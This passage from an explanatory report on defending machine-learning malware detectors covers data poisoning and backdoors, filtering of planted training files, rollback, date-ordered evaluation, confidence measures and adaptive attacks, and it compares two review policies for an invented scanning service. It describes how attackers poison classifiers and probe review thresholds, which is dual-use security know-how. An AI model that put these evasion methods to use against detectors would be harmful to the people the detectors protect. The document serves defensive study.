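1. Group the files labelled harmless by their most informative features, 16 in the case of malware detection.
2. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a model on it and on all the files labelled malicious.
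3. Add the groups that this model predicts best, 5% of the groups at a time, retraining after each addition.
4. Stop at 80% of the groups and discard the rest.

Planted files share a mark, so they tend to form small groups, and a model trained without them predicts their labels badly. A filter can use both traits to find them. When 0.5–4% of the training files were planted, the backdoor worked on 25–99% of marked malware without the filter and on 6–21% with it. On network traffic, filtering cut the backdoor's success rate from 51–88% to at most 6.5%.

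The filter depends on nobody having tampered with the files labelled malicious, so it would not stop the attack on spam filters described above. Each malware figure is an average of only four runs, two for each of two attacks. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to the method, though doing so would lower their success rate somewhat.

A more basic drawback of filtering is that it can remove useful training data along with planted files. The files that a model predicts worst include planted ones, but also the first products of a new publisher and the output of a new programming tool. Analysts review unfamiliar files so that the model can be trained on them. If a filter then deletes those files, the next model will be just as uncertain about the same software.

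Severi and colleagues' results suggest that filtering out suspicious groups can increase false positives. On malware, the false positive rate was 2.0–2.1% with the filter, and about 1.65% when they kept the groups and replaced only their most informative features with values from trusted files. At the invented service, the filter would wrongly flag 400 to 500 more harmless files a day. But keeping the groups gave hardly any protection, and the backdoor still worked on 25–68% of marked malware.

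Holding suspicious files is safer than deleting them. The service could keep each group out of training for a week, have an analyst examine one or two members in a sandbox, and release the group if later antivirus verdicts agree with its labels. The wait probably does little harm in quiet periods, because frequent retraining had diminishing returns in the VirusTotal experiment. It does more harm when a new family is spreading quickly, although the service can still block confirmed files by fingerprint.

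Miller, Hu and colleagues suggest another way to keep novel examples, which they did not test. A filter could create a separate component for spam that doesn't match the rest, instead of fitting one description to all of it. A planted batch would then mostly affect that component, which would lose importance when the attack stopped.

### Comparing models and going back

Before a new model replaces the old one, engineers can run both on a trusted test set, made up of files whose labels they have verified and that submitters can't influence. They can fill it with programs obtained directly from publishers and malware confirmed in investigations, and they must keep these files out of training. If the set contains 10,000 harmless files, a model with a false positive rate of 0.5% will flag about 50 of them. If the new model flags 100, something has gone wrong, but an increase to 60 could easily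 be chance.

The comparison will catch a poisoned model that performs worse overall, but it will usually miss a backdoor because no file in the test set carries the attacker's mark. Zhi and colleagues found no unusual drop in accuracy on unmarked images after their attack. The test set also goes out of date as software changes, so engineers need to keep adding recent files.

Trusted files can also help to remove a backdoor, but that takes many more of them. Severi and colleagues retrained a poisoned network-traffic classifier first on random labels, to erase what it had learned, and then on trusted data. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, the backdoor remained. With 5%, its success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove it completely. At the invented service, 5% of a single week's intake is 35,000 files, which would take the analysts more than a year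 to verify at 15 minutes each.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier model, is much faster than retraining if the service has kept one, but it is hard to know how far back to go. If the service finds a planted source four weeks after its first label, the last model without that source's files is four weeks behind on new malware. The service can use the old model while engineers remove the source's labels and train a new one. They can do this only if each label is stored with its source, date, analyst's name and a list of the models trained on it.

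The training method also affects how long planted data lasts. Li and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old files plus only the current month's 500 labels, so every label, good or bad, left the training data after a month. Chen and colleagues' Android detector instead continued training the previous month's model. Deleting a bad label from the records of such a system doesn't undo what the model learned from it, so engineers would have to restart from a copy of the model saved before the label arrived.

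## Testing the whole arrangement and choosing a policy

Engineers can replay the service's stored traffic to measure how well the classifier, the analysts and the retraining work together while malware keeps changing. They train a model on everything up to a given week, use the selection rule to choose files for review, test the model on the next week's files, then move forward a week and repeat. A trusted test set can show that a new model is worse than the old one, but not how well the whole arrangement works as malware changes.

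### Replaying old traffic fairly

A replay is misleading if the model learns anything that nobody knew at the time. Cross-validation, long the usual test for malware detectors, ignores dates. It shuffles the files, trains on some and tests on the rest, so variants of one attack usually end up in both the training and test sets. Putting the files in date order prevents this, but the labels need dates too. If antivirus products first recognised a March file as malicious in September, the model for April has to train on the file's March label, "harmless".

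Miller and colleagues measured the effect in their VirusTotal experiment, without any reviewer:

| Test | Training files predate test files | Training labels predate test files | Detection at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | No | No | 92% |
| Only files in date order | Yes | No | 91% |
| Files and labels in date order | Yes | Yes | 72% |

Dating only the files, and not their labels, made almost no difference. At a 1% false positive rate, detection was 76% with dated labels and 92% without. Labels from the future raise detection because much new malware is easy to catch once somebody has identified the first example, and these labels supply that identification in advance. When the researchers released each file's final label four weeks after the file appeared, detection rose to 80%, and with a one-week delay it rose to 84%. These two figures are best cases,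 because some malware goes unrecognised for much longer.

Only the training labels have to be early ones, and engineers should judge the model's verdicts against the most mature labels available. A service therefore has to store every label with its arrival date and never overwrite an early label with a later one. Analysts' labels need the same care. If a new selection rule picks a file that nobody reviewed at the time, engineers have to substitute a later verdict and add errors at their own analysts' error rate.

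The proportion of malware in the test matters as well as the timing, and *TESSERACT* (2024) emphasises both. Suppose a classifier detects 89% of malware and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless files. If half of the test files are malicious, 99% of its alarms are correct. At the invented service, where one file in 100 is malicious, it would raise 890 correct alarms and 495 false ones a day, so only 64% would be correct. *TESSERACT* also reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining, so engineers should look at each month's results as well as the average.

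### Whether the classifier knows when it is wrong

A review band works only if the classifier is less confident about its errors than about its correct verdicts. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) presents AURORA, a set of measures for testing whether this remains true under concept drift.

Its main measure, E-AURC, compares the classifier's confidence ranking with a perfect one. It ranks verdicts from most to least confident, averages the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on, then subtracts the best possible average. If one of five verdicts is wrong and ranked last, the rates are 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 20%. They average 4%, which is the best possible, so E-AURC is 0. If the wrong verdict is ranked first, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. They average 45.7%, so E-AURC is 41.7 percentage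 points.

The 2026 revision of the study trained ten Android malware classifiers on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with labels for 400 uncertain apps. It tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. Some classifiers had more than one way of measuring confidence, which made 16 combinations:

| Measure | Definition | Results across the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| E-AURC | Excess error of the confidence ranking | 4.53 to 8.20 |
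| Error capture | Share of a month's errors among its 400 least certain apps | 17.2% to 30.6% (random choice: 11.7%) |
| Effect of withholding | Change in F1 when the system withholds its least certain verdicts | −35.5 to +7.0 points |
| F1 trend | Median slope between all pairs of months | −1.61 to −0.81 points a month |
| Failure AUROC | Chance that an error ranks as less certain than a correct verdict | 0.48 to 0.65 in the last six months |
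| Referral rate | Share of apps withheld, where the target averaged 11.7% | 8.9% to 23.6% |

Every combination put less than a third of a month's errors among its 400 least certain apps. The ranking was better than chance, but most errors would have escaped review even though the system could refer roughly one app in nine. With 50 labels a month, the best combination captured 7.2% of errors. The invented service reviews a much smaller share of its intake than either of these budgets allows.

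DRMD, the learning-to-reject detector described earlier, had the highest F1 at 43.5%, but it was wrong on 13% of the 1% of verdicts it was most confident in. A simple neural network with an F1 of 38.5% had the best ranking (the lowest E-AURC). An operator who picks a classifier by F1 alone may therefore get a poor review queue.

The measures can also rank two uncertainty scores differently for a single classifier. With an adapted version of Chen and colleagues' detector, ordinary confidence captured 27.4% of errors and the pseudo loss 17.2%. But withholding apps by pseudo loss raised the F1 of the remaining verdicts from 39.1% to 43.2%, while withholding them by ordinary confidence lowered it to 25.8%. Withholding reduces F1 when it removes correct "malicious" verdicts faster than errors. The effect on F1 matters much more to a service that withholds doubtful verdicts than to one that only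 looks for errors to learn from.

The classifiers deteriorated at different rates on different data. The study also ran five of the methods on three older collections, and on two of these F1 mostly stayed level or rose. It assumed immediate, correct labels and tested only natural drift, with no apps from an attacker responding to the review system.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Stored traffic contains real attacks, but the attackers were responding to the old classifier and review policy. Replaying this traffic can show whether a new arrangement would have caught last year's files, but not how the attackers would have responded to that arrangement.

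*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that testers build after the defence is complete, using what they know about it. If engineers then change the defence, testers need a new attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Even tests intended to be adaptive can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all 13, and they concluded that testers have to tailor the attack to each defence.

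Malware studies show that testing a detector only against a fixed attack can greatly overstate how well it works. In *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a random-forest detector retrained on altered files caught all of them. After the program that generated those files was updated against the retrained detector, the detector caught only 0.29% of the new files. After the same kind of update to two other attack programs, the detector still caught 17% of the files from one and all of the files from the other.

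In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android detectors against an existing attack. That attack still succeeded on 36% of malware, and a different attack succeeded on 62%. Training against the second attack worked better, cutting both figures to 16% or less. In a further test, the defenders trained against only half of the code fragments that an attacker could insert. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker used the same half, and 91.3% of the time with the full set.

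Retraining on analysts' labels did not replace training against the attack. Over three years, attacks that were fixed at the start succeeded 99.9% of the time against detectors that were never updated and 98.2% of the time against detectors updated with 400 new labels a month. On detectors already trained against the attack, ordinary monthly updates raised its success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%, while updates that included newly altered apps kept it at 0.6%. The attackers never adapted to the updates, so the low success rates probably understate what adaptive attackers could achieve.

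Few studies put review and retraining inside the test. Li and colleagues note that none of the continual-learning methods they reviewed considered adversarial robustness. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, separate three settings that an operator could copy:

1. Nobody attacks, which shows the normal detection rate and false positive rate.
2. Testers attack the current model every month, but their files stay out of retraining. This isolates the weaknesses of each model.
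3. The altered files replace the originals in active learning, so they can influence later models. In one version, the attacker stops when the model allows a file. In the other, the attacker continues until the file is also too confidently classified for review.

In the second setting, the average success of five attacks against one neural network ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the attack. The paper's own design guarantees that adding features can never lower an app's malware score, and none of the five attacks got past it. The guarantee doesn't cover removing or disguising code, which the study left out.

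The third setting comes closest to testing a review rule, but an attacker at the invented service would also see the service's answers and could wait for retraining. The service could give an independent team 50 malicious programs, a description of the review policy and the retraining dates. The team would work against an isolated copy of the service, see only what a submitter sees, and have a fixed number of accounts. Analysts would receive the team's files mixed with ordinary ones. Over several retrainings, the service would record how many of the programs got through, how many submissions that took, how long each program remained undetected, and how many of them the analysts recognised. It would also record how much its detection of ordinary malware changed.

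A program counts as a success for the attackers if any of their methods gets it through. If two methods each succeed on 40% of the programs, their combined rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so averaging the two rates could understate the danger. Even if none of the 50 programs gets through, the team's true success rate on similar programs could be about 6%.

### Two policies for the invented service

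Under the *open policy*, analysts use all 80 daily reviews on files chosen at random from the band. The system holds every file in the band, tells the sender at once, and gives unreviewed files their automatic verdict at the end of the day.

Under the *quiet policy*, the system returns every automatic verdict immediately, without mentioning review. Analysts examine copies of 50 random files from the band, one file from each of 15 groups of near-copies, and 15 random files that the classifier confidently allowed. Each group of linked accounts can take up at most five reviews a day. When analysts find malware, software blocks its near-copies too.

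As before, suppose that 60 of the 200 altered files score in the band. Forty of them form two groups of 20 near-copies, and the other 20 don't resemble any other files. The remaining 940 files in the band are harmless and include 18 similar groups. Suppose also that analysts make no mistakes.

| Result | Open policy | Quiet policy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered files reviewed a day | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Altered files identified a day, including near-copies | 4.8 | 37 |
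| Altered files found among those confidently allowed | None | One in 47 days |
| What ten answers can reveal | The score below which files escape review | The blocking threshold |
| Harmless files delayed a day | 940 | None |
| Reviews that one source can take by sending 1,000 extra files | 40 | 5 |

Analysts review almost the same number of altered files under either policy. The quiet policy identifies far more because it has a 91% chance of reviewing at least one member of each malicious group and then blocks the rest of that group. Most of this gain comes from grouping, not from how the policy divides its reviews. If the open policy also blocked near-copies, it would identify about 34 a day.

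The policies differ more in what they reveal to attackers. Under the quiet policy, an attacker may stop editing a file as soon as the service allows it, while its score is still inside the band. Under the open policy, the attacker can learn from hold notices to make one more edit and avoid review.

Hiding review lets some customers receive altered files that the open policy would have stopped. Suppose 30 of the 60 altered files in the band score below the blocking threshold of 0.09. The open policy stops an average of 2.4 of these before anyone receives them and releases the other 27.6 at the end of the day. The quiet policy releases all 30 immediately, then blocks about 19 of them for later customers.

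Honest senders get faster answers under the quiet policy, but a wrong verdict can now affect 20 files instead of one. If analysts had the same 5% false-flag rate as Miller and colleagues' fallible reviewer, they would wrongly condemn a member of a harmless group about 1.6 times a day, which could block about 30 harmless files a day. The service should have a second analyst check another member before it blocks a group, which would add a few reviews a day. The limit on sources also puts large publishers at a disadvantage.

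If every altered file is different, the quiet policy's 15 group reviews find nothing, and it identifies only three altered files a day, while the open policy still identifies 4.8. By this count, the quiet policy is better only if a malicious group of 20 appears at least once every ten days or so. The comparison also assumes that hold notices don't change attackers' behaviour. If the notices led attackers to make enough extra edits to cut the share of altered files in the band from 30% to below about 18%, the quiet policy would be better even when every altered file was different.

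A download scanner that faces large campaigns should therefore prefer the quiet policy. A company that mostly faces intruders who build one file for one victim has more reason to hold files, because blocking later copies won't help that victim. It would be even better for the company to hold files without saying why.

### What to measure once it is running

After choosing a policy, the service should compare its assumptions with what happens. The most useful data are evasions confirmed later through other companies' verdicts and incident reports. If the open policy's figures are right, then of 400 confirmed evasions, analysts will have reviewed about 10, another 110 will have been in the band but not reviewed, and the classifier will have confidently allowed 280. That puts 30% in the band, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. A fall to 27% could easily be chance, but a fall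 to 20% would be a real change.

| Measure | What an increase may signal |
|---|---|
| Confirmed evasions that analysts reviewed and called harmless | A disguise that fools people |
| Confirmed evasions in the band but unreviewed | Too few reviews, a flood, or a poor selection rule |
| Confirmed evasions confidently allowed | Attackers have learned to leave the band, or the model has drifted |
| Time from submission to an analyst's verdict | A flood, harder files or too few staff |
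| Labels later reversed | Tired analysts, a new disguise or missing evidence |
| Share of reviews and training labels from the five largest sources | Flooding, attempted poisoning or a publisher's release day |
| Submissions with a near-copy in the previous week | Probing, or developers sending successive builds |
| Files scoring in the band | Drift, a model fault or a new product |

Waiting time should include files that analysts never reach, since otherwise the average can stay low while the backlog grows. A sudden drop in waiting time may mean that analysts are rushing, especially if more labels are later reversed. The service should compare reversals at the same age, for example 30 days after each label, because there has been little time to find errors in last week's labels.

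The measures are also easier to interpret together. If near-copies increase and, a few weeks later, more confirmed evasions turn out to be files the classifier confidently allowed, probing has probably succeeded. Reviewing more files in the band would then do little. The service should search for files related to the confirmed evasions, move some reviews to allowed files that a second model flags, and repeat the adaptive test on the revised arrangement.
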